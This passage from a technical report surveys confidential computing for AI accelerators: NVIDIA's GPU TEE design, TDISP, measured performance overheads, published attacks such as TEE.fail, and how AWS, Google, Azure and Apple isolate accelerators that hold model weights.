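Both ends of an encrypted link need a key. If the accelerator has no encryption hardware, designers can decrypt the data with a program on the GPU, as HIX does, or put a controller next to the card, as ccAI does. Graviton, the first accelerator TEE in Wang and colleagues' survey, instead makes the GPU's command processor responsible for security.

Graviton's basic unit is a secure context, a set of GPU memory, command queues and registers that belongs to one application.

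1. The GPU's runtime library, running in a CPU enclave, authenticates the GPU and agrees on session keys with the command processor.
2. The untrusted driver still chooses which GPU memory to allocate, but it can't write the GPU's page tables. It has to ask the command processor, which records the owner of each page and refuses to map it into another context.
3. The runtime library verifies that neither the host nor another context can reach the new memory.
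4. The library encrypts data and commands before they leave the enclave.
5. When the context ends, the command processor clears its memory before anyone else can use it.

The GPU's cores, memory management unit and memory controller stay the same. Volos and colleagues considered this essential because extra checks on every memory access would slow a GPU severely.

The Graviton paper tested its design on NVIDIA Titan GPUs, with software on the host emulating the new functions. Machine learning benchmarks ran 17–33% slower, mostly because commands and data had to be encrypted. These figures are only a rough guide to how real hardware would perform, but they did show that encryption would be the main source of slowdown there too.

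### NVIDIA's version

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs and the newer Blackwell generation support confidential computing, but much of the design is secret. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) reconstructed parts of it by modifying the open-source part of the driver and recording its exchanges with an H100.

A firewall inside the GPU blocks the host from most control registers and from a protected region that can cover about 90% of GPU memory. Once a compute engine has accessed this region, it can't access memory outside the region. Data can enter or leave the region only through engines that decrypt and encrypt it.

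1. The driver, inside a confidential virtual machine, agrees on a master secret with a management processor on the GPU. They use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard that lets hardware components prove their identity and exchange keys.
2. Both sides derive separate keys from this secret. The H100 has 12 for its management and security processors and 32 for its eight copy engines, with different keys for each direction and for the kernel and ordinary programs.
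3. The virtual machine requests a signed report with 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings, and compares them with reference values from NVIDIA. The GPU runs programs only after this check succeeds.
4. To send data, the CPU encrypts it in private memory and copies the ciphertext to a bounce buffer.
5. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext by DMA, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return the same way in reverse.

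The cipher, AES-GCM, combines each message with a pseudo-random stream of bits. The stream depends on the key and on a number called the initialisation vector (IV). If two messages *m*₁ and *m*₂ used the same key and IV, an attacker could combine their ciphertexts to get

*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂,

where ⊕ gives 1 for each position at which two bits differ. The stream cancels out, which can reveal a lot about both messages. To prevent this, the CPU and GPU each keep a counter and increase it after every message. The counter also stops an attacker from replaying an old message, because the receiver uses its own current count and the check fails.

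Commands need protection too. The driver first sends signed set-up commands, which the GPU's security processor verifies. These commands create 16 channels with their queues inside the protected region. The driver then sends encrypted memory-management commands through these channels.

For models that need several GPUs, all eight Hopper GPUs in a server can be assigned to one virtual machine. Hopper encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the CPU, but not traffic between GPUs over NVLink. Blackwell encrypts both.

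### Letting the device into private memory

Bounce buffers slow transfers because software has to encrypt and copy the data. TDISP removes the need for them by letting an enclave check a device and then give it access to private memory. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains the PCIe standard, developed TDISP.

TDISP relies on SPDM to establish the device's identity and on PCIe IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) to protect the link. With IDE, hardware at each end encrypts the contents of every packet, and an authentication tag reveals any change to the contents or the header. Headers normally stay readable so that switches can route the packets. Someone with a probe can therefore still see when packets pass, how large they are and which addresses they go to.

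A trusted manager on the host works with a security manager in the device. The host's manager is the TDX module on Intel, the SEV firmware on AMD and the Realm Management Monitor on Arm. The ordinary hypervisor still assigns the device to a virtual machine and sets its address ranges, but the device must go through the following states before it can handle secrets.

| State | What happens | How it ends |
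|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | The hypervisor configures the device, which holds no secrets | The trusted manager asks the device to lock its settings |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | The enclave checks the device's identity, firmware, address ranges and settings | The enclave accepts the device, and the manager starts it |
| RUN | The device can use the enclave's private memory, and the enclave can use the device's protected registers | The manager stops the device |
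| ERROR | The device has detected a forbidden change and protects its secrets | The manager stops the device, which returns to the unlocked state |

If the hypervisor changes the GPU's address range after the enclave has checked it, the root complex in HIX would discard the change. A TDISP device instead enters the error state and stops handling the enclave's data. The enclave can then no longer use the GPU, but the attacker doesn't get the weights.

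Each IDE packet also carries a bit that shows whether it comes from a TEE, so the device can distinguish the enclave's requests from the hypervisor's even though both arrive through the same root complex.

Intel's TDX Connect, AMD's SEV-TIO and Arm's device assignment all use this process. Once the enclave accepts the device, the CPU lets the device's DMA requests reach private pages. The CPU's memory controller encrypts data in host memory and IDE encrypts it on the link, so software doesn't have to encrypt the data or copy it to a shared buffer.

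Direct access makes a compromised accelerator more dangerous. With a bounce buffer, the GPU can reach only the pages that the enclave shares. Under TDISP, it can reach any private page that the trusted I/O page tables include. If an enclave maps all its memory for convenience, the GPU can access everything in it, including the enclave's keys. Enclaves should therefore map only the buffers that the GPU needs.

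TDISP also requires support from the CPU, the accelerator, their firmware and the driver. Any PCIe switch between the CPU and the accelerator has to pass IDE packets through intact. In an August 2025 paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed TDISP as an option for Blackwell but not Hopper, but elsewhere described it as a future alternative for the B100 and B200. Intel's Xeon 6 and AMD's EPYC 9005 series include processors with IDE. Linux 6.19, from early 2026, added common support for authenticating devices and encrypting their links, and SEV-TIO was the first to use it. Later versions are to add the step in which a guest accepts a device.

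A bridged accelerator can't use TDISP, because the protocol needs a security manager and encryption hardware in the device.

### Where the time goes

Yang, Sonji and Jog report the most detailed measurements in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*. They compared a TDX virtual machine with an ordinary one on a server with an H100 NVL and two Intel Xeon 6530 processors.

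| Operation | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Running a GPU program on data already in GPU memory | 0.48% longer |
| Launching a GPU program | 1.42 times as long |
| Copying data | 5.8 times as long |
| Allocating GPU memory | 5.67 times as long |
| Freeing GPU memory | 10.54 times as long |

These are averages, and individual programs differed widely. Copying took only 17% longer in one and almost 20 times as long in another.

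The H100 works on plaintext in its HBM, so confidential mode hardly slows computation. It does slow copying, because the CPU encrypts the data in software. Transfers reached at most 3.03 GB per second, just below the 3.36 GB per second that one CPU core could encrypt. The link's theoretical maximum is about 63 GB per second.

The effect on a language model depends on which data crosses the link. For the model with 8 billion parameters and the 4,096-token prompt from the earlier example, the transfer times would be:

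| Data | Size | At 63 GB/s | At 3.03 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16 GB | 0.25 s | 5.3 s |
| Prompt | 16 KB | 0.3 µs | 5.4 µs |

Loading the weights takes about five seconds longer. If the server then keeps the model for an hour, this adds 0.14% to the total time. If it switches models every 30 seconds, the extra loading time equals about 17% of each interval.

*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this unfavourable case. One H100 served three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters but held only one at a time, so it kept swapping them. It processed 45–70% more requests in normal mode than in confidential mode, so confidential mode reduced throughput by 31–41%. With a limit of 40 seconds per request, the server answered 50% of requests in time in confidential mode and 70% in normal mode. With a limit of 80 seconds,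 both figures were above 90%.

This is good evidence about servers that offer many rarely used models on a few GPUs, but much weaker evidence about a busy service that keeps one model loaded.

Small transfers are slow because every transfer has a fixed overhead, whatever its size. Encrypting the prompt in the table takes only a few microseconds, but the driver may also have to allocate a shared buffer, change the protection of its pages and call the hypervisor. Under TDX, each of these calls goes through the TDX module, and Yang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that this can increase a call's latency by more than 470%. Gu and colleagues also found that for messages of 8 to 256 bytes between the driver and the GPU's management processor, size made little difference because the fixed overhead of the request dominated.

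A program that sends thousands of small messages incurs these overheads with every message. Honeycomb's graph-search program, which made 108,000 tiny transfers, had the same problem. Developers can reduce the overhead by combining messages, or by merging GPU programs so that there are fewer launches. But a very large program takes longer to launch the first time, and Yang and colleagues found that merging them all into one was not the fastest option.

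Larger batches also reduce the slowdown, because the GPU does more work for each launch and transfer. When Yang and colleagues trained six image classifiers with 64 images per batch, confidential mode reduced throughput by 24% on average. With 1,024 images per batch, the reduction was 7.3%.

#### When the GPU runs out of memory

NVIDIA's unified virtual memory lets programs treat CPU and GPU memory as one address space. If the GPU needs a page that is in CPU memory, it stops and requests the page from the driver. This made GPU programs 5.29 times slower on average even without confidential mode. With confidential mode, they were 189 times slower than programs that copied their data in advance without encryption.

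In *LÆGIS*, Yang and Jog traced part of this slowdown to the IV counter. The CPU and GPU must use the same IV for each page, so the CPU can't encrypt a page until it knows the order in which the GPU will receive the pages. The GPU must then wait for the encryption. The driver also encrypts pages at only 1.3 GB per second, because the Linux encryption functions it uses don't spread the work over several cores.

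LÆGIS stores a separate IV for each page in the GPU's HBM, so the CPU can encrypt pages before the GPU requests them. In simulations, programs ran 2.22 times faster on average than in the existing confidential mode, but LÆGIS would require changes to the GPU. A simpler solution for AI is to avoid automatic page transfers and choose a model that fits in GPU memory.

#### A simulated cost of 40–45%

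Wang and colleagues report much higher overheads for language models, but they measured something different. In SCALE-Sim, an NPU simulator, protection added 48–73% to the time before the first token and 40–45% to the time to generate the rest, for models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters.

In this simulation, the CPU and the accelerator each encrypt their own memory, using blocks of different sizes. A CPU normally protects memory in 64-byte blocks, while an accelerator works more efficiently with blocks of kilobytes or megabytes. The two sides therefore have to exchange information about their blocks and re-encrypt data whenever it moves between them. TDISP removes the bounce buffer but doesn't resolve the difference in block size.

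The result is a useful warning for designers of accelerators with encrypted memory, but it is poor evidence of how much link encryption slows an H100, which doesn't encrypt its HBM. A server that keeps its model on the GPU also sends very little data over the link for each token. ccAI's measurements on real accelerators are closer to that case, and they show that encrypting the link increased response times by less than 6%.

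TDISP should make loading much faster because dedicated hardware does the encryption. Nertney and Mandakolathur say it performs better than bounce buffers on Blackwell but give no figures. Some overhead will remain because a confidential virtual machine still takes longer on some operations that involve the hypervisor.

### Attacks on the CPU's encrypted memory

An attacker who can reach the PCIe slot can usually reach the memory slots too. Encrypting the link is then only part of the defence, because the enclave also keeps weights, prompts and keys in host memory.

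In 2025, two attacks called WireTap and Battering RAM broke Intel SGX with an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot. Both worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the method to DDR5, which current servers use. They built their interposer for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. An earlier estimate for such a setup was about $170,000.

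The attack works because the memory encryption in Intel's and AMD's server processors produces the same ciphertext whenever the same data is written to the same address. The attacker can't decrypt the ciphertext directly but can recognise repeated values.

1. The attacker controls the operating system and makes it place the data of interest on the memory module with the interposer.
2. They pause the enclave at chosen moments and clear the CPU's caches, which forces it to read the data from memory again.
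3. The enclave creates a signature using a secret number *k*. It first fills a table with precomputed values, and the attacker records the ciphertext of each entry.
4. The enclave uses a few bits of *k* at a time to choose an entry from the table. The attacker matches the ciphertext to the recorded entries and learns those bits.
5. With all of *k*, the attacker can calculate the signing key.

Chuang and colleagues used this to extract the key that certifies Intel's attestation reports, from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With this key, they could make an unprotected computer look like a genuine TDX machine. Foreshadow had created the same danger for SGX.

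The attack also defeated NVIDIA's confidential computing in applications built with dstack, software for running programs in TDX. Chuang and colleagues took an NVIDIA attestation from another computer and presented it as their own, then ran GPU work without any TEE protection. The GPU's report was genuine, but nothing reliably linked it to the machine that presented it, so they didn't have to break the GPU's encryption or extract its key. Wang and colleagues note that there is no standard process for attesting a CPU and an accelerator together.

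On AMD's Zen 5 processors, researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it can't hide ciphertext from someone who reads the memory bus.

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack applies to its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors and says that such physical attacks remain out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel also told them a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in current processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope.

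NVIDIA's design relies on the CPU's TEE. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection from interposers on both PCIe and DDR memory as a goal, but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". Two months after their August 2025 update, *TEE.fail* showed that an inexpensive DDR5 interposer could defeat the CPU's part of the protection.

When the link is encrypted, an attack is still much harder than plugging in an analyser. *TEE.fail* requires a modified memory module, careful timing and control of the operating system. A malicious cloud operator could arrange all of these, but a technician with brief access to the server probably could not.

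### Flaws in PCIe IDE

Link encryption has had problems of its own. In December 2025, PCI-SIG disclosed three flaws in the IDE specification that The Hacker News (2025) credits four Intel employees with finding. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, describes how each could make a device or CPU accept old or incorrect data:

- **Reordered packets (CVE-2025-9612).** The receiver lacks one integrity check, so an attacker may be able to change the order of packets without detection.
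- **Wrong replies (CVE-2025-9613).** After a read request times out, the receiver may not fully clear its record of it. An attacker can then inject a reply with a matching tag, and the receiver may accept it as the answer to a different request.
- **Delayed writes (CVE-2025-9614).** If the two ends don't properly clear or re-key an encrypted stream, data from before the change may still be accepted afterwards.

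These attacks need physical or low-level access to the PCIe interface, and they mainly threaten data integrity. For example, an accelerator might use part of an old prompt or an outdated command, even though the attacker couldn't read either. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* gives the reordering flaw a low rating of 1.8 out of 10.

According to SC Media's *New PCIe flaws hit Intel, AMD processors*, the flaws affect certain Xeon 6 processors and the EPYC 9005 series. PCI-SIG drafted a change to the specification. In the CERT/CC notice, Sarvepalli (2025) advises manufacturers to follow the corrected standard and users to install firmware updates. The flaws are much less serious than *TEE.fail* because they are hard to exploit and manufacturers can correct them.

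### What NVIDIA's bounce buffers reveal

A hostile hypervisor can't decrypt the data in NVIDIA's bounce buffers, but it can watch the buffers without physical access. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its messages to the GPU's management processor but not their headers. The headers include sequence numbers and message lengths, which can reveal the type of some commands with high accuracy.

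The attacker first has to find these messages in the virtual machine's shared memory. An address table makes this easy because its first entry contains the table's own address. The attacker can check whether each 4 KB page starts with its own address, then follow the table to all the queues.

Gu and colleagues also timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the management processor. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of up to 256 bytes, so an observer could estimate the size of a hidden transfer from its duration. They recommend encrypting the headers and either making all requests take the same time or adding random delays.

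The researchers reported these findings to NVIDIA's security team. None of the findings exposed weights or prompts, but an attacker could use them to learn when the enclave was performing particular operations, which might help with another attack. TDISP would remove the bounce buffers for bulk data, but someone with a probe could still measure the size and timing of packets on the link.

| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker gains | Response |
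|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser on a plaintext link | Physical | Weights, prompts and answers | Encrypt the link |
| *TEE.fail* | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Keys and forged attestation | Intel and AMD consider it out of scope |
| IDE flaws | Physical or low-level access to PCIe | Old or wrong data accepted | Corrected specification and firmware updates |
| Watching NVIDIA's bounce buffers | Control of the hypervisor | Command types and transfer sizes | Gu and colleagues recommend encrypted headers and constant timing |

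Since Intel and AMD won't fix *TEE.fail* in current processors, some operators have started to verify where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adding proof that a server is in a secure data centre, or accepting only specific CPUs they know are in one. This keeps out an attacker who runs a TEE at home. A cloud customer still has to trust the people who control access to the building.

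## How do cloud services isolate accelerators today?

Cloud companies combine some of these controls with encryption, signed software and limits on their own staff. AI developers often depend on protections from several companies at once. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that Anthropic trains and runs its models on AWS's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. If a model runs on all three, its security is limited by the least secure of them.

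### When the whole virtual machine is the TEE

In the second form of bridging that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the entire virtual machine counts as the TEE. This places its accelerator inside the boundary "by definition", but does not prevent a hypervisor from reading memory.

With an SEV-SNP virtual machine, for example, an older GPU without TEE features can use only memory pages that the virtual machine shares with the host. No other customer can use the GPU, but the hypervisor can read the weights and any other data in those pages, and it can also map the GPU's own memory.

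The definition therefore holds only if the model owner trusts the hypervisor or the accelerator can receive the machine's private data without exposing it. Receiving the data safely requires an accelerator that can decrypt data itself, like NVIDIA's H100, or one that can access private memory through TDISP.

### Older GPUs in confidential virtual machines

Sato, Uranami and colleagues, in *Towards GPU Passthrough in Intel TDX*, a 2025 paper from Waseda University, compare what happens when a confidential virtual machine uses an older GPU anyway. On SEV-SNP this already works, with experimental patches to Linux and to NVIDIA's open-source driver:

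1. When the driver maps a region of memory for the GPU, it asks the machine's kernel to share that region.
2. The kernel clears the encryption bit in its own page table entries, so the memory controller stops encrypting those pages.
3. It runs an instruction called PVALIDATE to update the pages' status, then flushes cached address translations.
4. The GPU reads and writes the pages in plaintext, at close to the normal speed of the PCIe link.
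5. When the driver removes the mapping, the kernel makes the pages private again.

The rest of the machine's memory stays encrypted. This protects encryption keys and other data that the GPU never needs, but not the weights, prompts or answers.

Intel TDX had no equivalent patches when Sato and colleagues wrote. A TDX guest can't change a page's encryption directly, because the trusted TDX module manages the table that controls encryption. The guest has to request a shared mapping from the hypervisor, and later accept the page again to make it private. Linux already has functions for this, so Sato and colleagues expect the patch to be fairly simple. They predict that each conversion will be slower than on SEV-SNP, where they count no hypervisor calls.

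That contrast looks overstated. On SEV-SNP, only the host can change a page's owner in the hardware's table, and PVALIDATE only lets the guest confirm its side of the change. Linux guests on SEV-SNP therefore also call the hypervisor when they share a page. TDX may still be slower, but the size of the gap would have to be measured. It would matter little for a driver that shares one buffer at startup and keeps reusing it.

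The speed figures are also incomplete, because Sato and colleagues did not measure a GPU inside a TDX virtual machine. They cite an earlier measurement of 22.0 GB per second on SEV-SNP, 18% below the 26.9 GB per second reached without virtualisation. Their own tests used an NVIDIA RTX A2000 on Intel servers with no confidential features turned on. Transfers reached 25.8 GB per second with and without an ordinary virtual machine, and were 25–50% slower when the driver first had to copy the data into a suitable buffer.

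At 22 GB per second, the older GPU would load 16 GB of weights in about 0.7 seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds for an H100 in confidential mode. The older GPU is faster because its data is unencrypted. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that both platforms "ultimately expose plaintext to achieve GPU functionality".

### AWS: trusting the hypervisor

AWS instead asks customers to trust its hypervisor. Its servers use the Nitro System, which moves networking, storage and management onto separate cards with their own processors. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the hypervisor that remains on the main processor divides up memory and CPU cores and assigns accelerators, including GPUs and AWS's own chips, to virtual machines. It has no shell, network stack or device drivers, so administrators cannot log in to it.

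One of the cards, the Nitro Controller, checks the server's firmware before the main processors start and loads a signed copy of the hypervisor. On production servers, AWS can also use a security chip between the processors and the baseboard management controller to firewall their connection, because the controller could otherwise give an attacker a way around the page tables.

AWS claims that its operators have no mechanism for accessing data that customers send to an accelerator or GPU. The claim covers instances with Trainium and Inferentia, AWS's own AI chips, and its P4, P5, G5 and G6 GPU instances. Staff can use only a limited set of logged administrative functions, none of which give access to customer data. AWS acknowledges that, because of this restriction, its engineers can't debug a server in place when a fault is hard to find and have to work with the customer to reproduce the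 problem on separate hardware. AWS has also written the restriction into its service terms.

This is the whole-virtual-machine option with a trusted hypervisor, so the accelerator is inside the boundary. The boundary keeps out other customers and individual AWS employees, but there is no technical barrier against AWS as a company, which signs the hypervisor and can replace it while customers' machines are running.

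The customer's own software is a risk too. In *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits advises customers to treat a compromise of any one component as a compromise of the whole enclave. A full virtual machine with an operating system, an accelerator driver and an AI framework has many more components that could be compromised than an enclave does.

AWS encrypts CPU memory on its newer processors, but only instances with SEV-SNP enabled have their own key. Jang found no public documentation of memory encryption on Trainium or Inferentia. She also writes that AWS customers can use NVIDIA's confidential mode on top of Nitro. However, that mode needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, and AWS bases its claims about GPU instances on Nitro alone.

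#### What NCC Group reviewed

In late 2022, AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design, and Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, announced the result the following May. The review covered seven claims, including that no employee can log in to a host, that no administrative function can access customer content there, and that hosts run only tested and signed software. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, quotes NCC Group's conclusion that it "found no gaps in the Nitro System" that would compromise these claims.

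Redford and Kuan (2023) do not discuss accelerators in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of their report. They list the Nitro hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and their firmware, and physical security as out of scope. They interviewed AWS engineers and read internal documents but did no hands-on testing, and they state that they can't confirm whether the system matches its design.

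AWS still cites the review directly after its claims about Trainium and Inferentia. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also say a third party has verified AWS's restrictions on operators. The review is fair evidence that the design gives AWS staff no ordinary way into a server, and accelerator instances share that design. The review does not cover how well the hypervisor separates two customers' accelerators, or whether AWS clears a chip before the next customer gets it.

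#### Proofs about the hypervisor

AWS has since worked on the part that NCC Group left out. The Nitro Isolation Engine, announced in *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), is a small program beneath the Nitro hypervisor that controls the second-stage page tables, much as the monitor in pKVM does. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the rest of the hypervisor has to go through the engine to reach a virtual machine's memory, CPU registers or I/O devices.

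AWS engineers used the proof checker Isabelle/HOL to show that one virtual machine can't read or change another's private data. The models and proofs, which came to about 330,000 lines in 2026, cover the operations that create, run and shut down a virtual machine. They assume that the hardware and the Rust compiler work correctly.

The proofs don't yet extend to accelerators. Chong, Dockins and colleagues list the management of PCI devices, which would matter most for a GPU or Trainium card, among the functions still to be verified. The engine also runs only on instances with AWS's Graviton5 processor, while the P4, P5, G5 and G6 instances use Intel or AMD processors. Wilson (2026) nevertheless told a conference in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that AWS enforces confidentiality across AI accelerators "by design". This is still a company claim, but outsiders may be able to test more of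 it later because AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs.

#### What AWS can attest

Nitro Enclaves originally ran only on the CPU, but Amazon announced plans to connect them to accelerators. In 2025 AWS introduced EC2 Instance Attestation, a related feature for whole virtual machines. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of a company talk, describes its use on GPU and accelerator instances. A virtual security chip signs a measurement of the machine's software, and AWS's key service can check this measurement before releasing the key to a model's weights.

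AWS describes this attestation as proof of the software, drivers and boot process, but doesn't mention the accelerator's identity or firmware. A model owner can therefore check that the right Trainium driver is running, but has to rely on Nitro to ensure that the driver is connected to a genuine chip with unaltered firmware and no leftover data.

The key service is another weak point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who takes over the model owner's AWS administrator account could edit the key's access policy and decrypt the weights without needing access to the accelerator.

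### Google: a hardened platform around the TPU

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on personal data from users' devices. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes the hardware as TPUs with "Titanium Intelligence Enclaves". Jang reports that a Google representative told a workshop the month before the launch that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, although the name suggests a TEE inside the TPU.

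Google's technical brief describes a hardened TPU platform with security "comparable to a typical TEE". The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that an AMD-based TEE protects both the CPU and TPU workloads. Google's more careful wording suggests that the TPUs have a separate arrangement. The two statements are compatible if most of the protection comes from the server around the TPU, which would make this a form of bridging.

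Google claims that its TPU servers, starting with the sixth generation (Trillium), run only attested software, shut out administrators and resist physical theft of data. It says it also uses memory encryption, IOMMU protections and a TPU platform with no shell access. The memory encryption probably applies to the host, since Jang found no public documentation of it on the TPU itself, even for the seventh generation. Google has not publicly explained how it sets up the IOMMU or which software controls it.

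The service runs on many servers, so they attest to each other and encrypt the data they exchange. But TPUs also exchange data over direct links between chips, and it is unclear whether the encryption extends to those links.

NCC Group also reviewed this system, starting with the architecture in spring 2025 and then examining selected components in detail (*Public Report*, 2025). NCC Group (2025) had pointers to Google's code as well as documentation, so it could look more closely than the AWS reviewers had. It considered its coverage reasonable overall but noted limits for several components, including the attestation and encryption between the front-end services and the part that runs the model. These checks should stop a prompt from reaching a false or altered TPU server.

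One of the review's findings was a timing side channel that could help an attacker work out who sent a request. The flaw is in the relay that hides users' internet addresses and doesn't involve the TPU. The review is better evidence about the service around the TPUs than about their isolation.

Outsiders can check little for themselves because Google has published neither the source code nor the finished programs, according to *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that compares six confidential inference designs. Google also makes the TPU, issues the certificates that vouch for it, and runs the service. The paper's text criticises this arrangement, but its table gives Google full marks for separating the operator from the party that vouches for the hardware. The criticism is more convincing, because only Google can vouch for the TPU, even though AMD can vouch for the CPU.

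The Google representative told Jang's workshop that Google Cloud also offers NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing, which customers can choose if they want an outside company to vouch for the accelerator.

### Microsoft: confidential GPUs

Microsoft Azure's confidential GPU machines, the NCCads H100 v5 series from 2024, each combine an SEV-SNP virtual machine with one NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. Microsoft's hypervisor still assigns the GPU and schedules the CPU cores, but the customer doesn't have to trust it with plaintext, because the virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange.

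Attestation here covers the accelerator. The customer can check one report based on AMD's keys for the CPU and another based on NVIDIA's keys for the GPU, so they don't have to rely on Microsoft's word alone about its servers. This is the clearest advantage over Trainium and TPUs.

The customer still depends on some things that are hard to inspect, including NVIDIA's partly secret design and, in Azure's confidential virtual machines, a layer of Microsoft firmware that runs with more privileges than the customer's operating system. *TEE.fail* also showed that valid reports from a CPU and a GPU don't automatically prove that the two are in the same server.

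*OpenPcc* describes one way to join the reports, in a prototype with Intel TDX and an H100:

1. The server creates a key pair inside its confidential virtual machine.
2. A verifier checks the evidence from the CPU and GPU and signs a single token that covers both, along with the server's public key.
3. The user's software checks the token and then encrypts the prompt so that only that virtual machine can read it.

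With Llama 3 8B, the extra work for each request took less than a tenth of the time the GPU spent on the model. A cloud company could therefore offer this kind of check with little overhead on hardware that anyone can buy. The check wouldn't stop an attacker who has stolen a CPU's attestation key, because the forged CPU evidence would look genuine to the verifier.

The H100 in these machines has 94 GB of memory, which is less than the 140 GB that a model with 70 billion parameters needs.

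### Apple: one chip for both

Apple runs larger requests from its Apple Intelligence features on Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in 2024. The servers use Apple processors, which have the CPU and accelerators on the same chip. The weights and prompts never cross a PCIe link to a separate card, so an attacker can't tap such a link or swap the card's address ranges. Apple's processors also have an IOMMU for each component that uses DMA.

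This design simplifies attestation because one chip can attest to both the CPU and the accelerators, so an attacker can't present a report from a GPU in another machine. But Apple makes the chip, runs the service and issues the certificates. *OpenPcc* argues that this makes the guarantees questionable, since a flaw or a malicious insider at Apple could undermine both the hardware and the service.

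Apple lets outsiders inspect more than Google does. It publishes its servers' software images in a public log, and it says users' devices send requests only to servers whose software appears in the log. Researchers can examine these images and run them in a test environment on a Mac, but they can't rebuild them from source because Apple has published only part of the code and the build process. They also can't examine the production hardware, though Apple says it takes detailed images of server components during manufacturing to look for tampering.

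*LeftoverLocals* showed on an M2 MacBook Air that an accelerator can still have isolation problems when it shares a chip with the CPU. Apple promises that its servers keep no data from a request after it finishes, so its software has to clear the accelerator's memory between users wherever the chip doesn't.

### Which controls the companies document

The four services differ most in how much they depend on the controls from the earlier sections. The table shows what the companies have made public about each one.

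| | Hypervisor reserves the accelerator | CPU core allocation | PCIe isolation | Write-only regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | Yes | Yes, for fixed-performance instances | Little detail for accelerators | Not described |
| Google Private AI Compute | Not described | Not described | IOMMU protections, without details | Not described |
| Azure with an H100 | Yes, but confidentiality doesn't depend on it | Not needed to protect data on the GPU | Encrypted data on the link | Not described |
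| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Not described | Not described | No separate accelerator card | Not described |

The documentation gaps are largest for the accelerators that most need external controls. Trainium and TPUs have no documented memory encryption, so their safety depends on page tables, IOMMU settings and PCIe routing that AWS and Google have barely described. Both companies may well use stricter settings than they publish, but a model owner can't verify settings that are unpublished and not covered by attestation.
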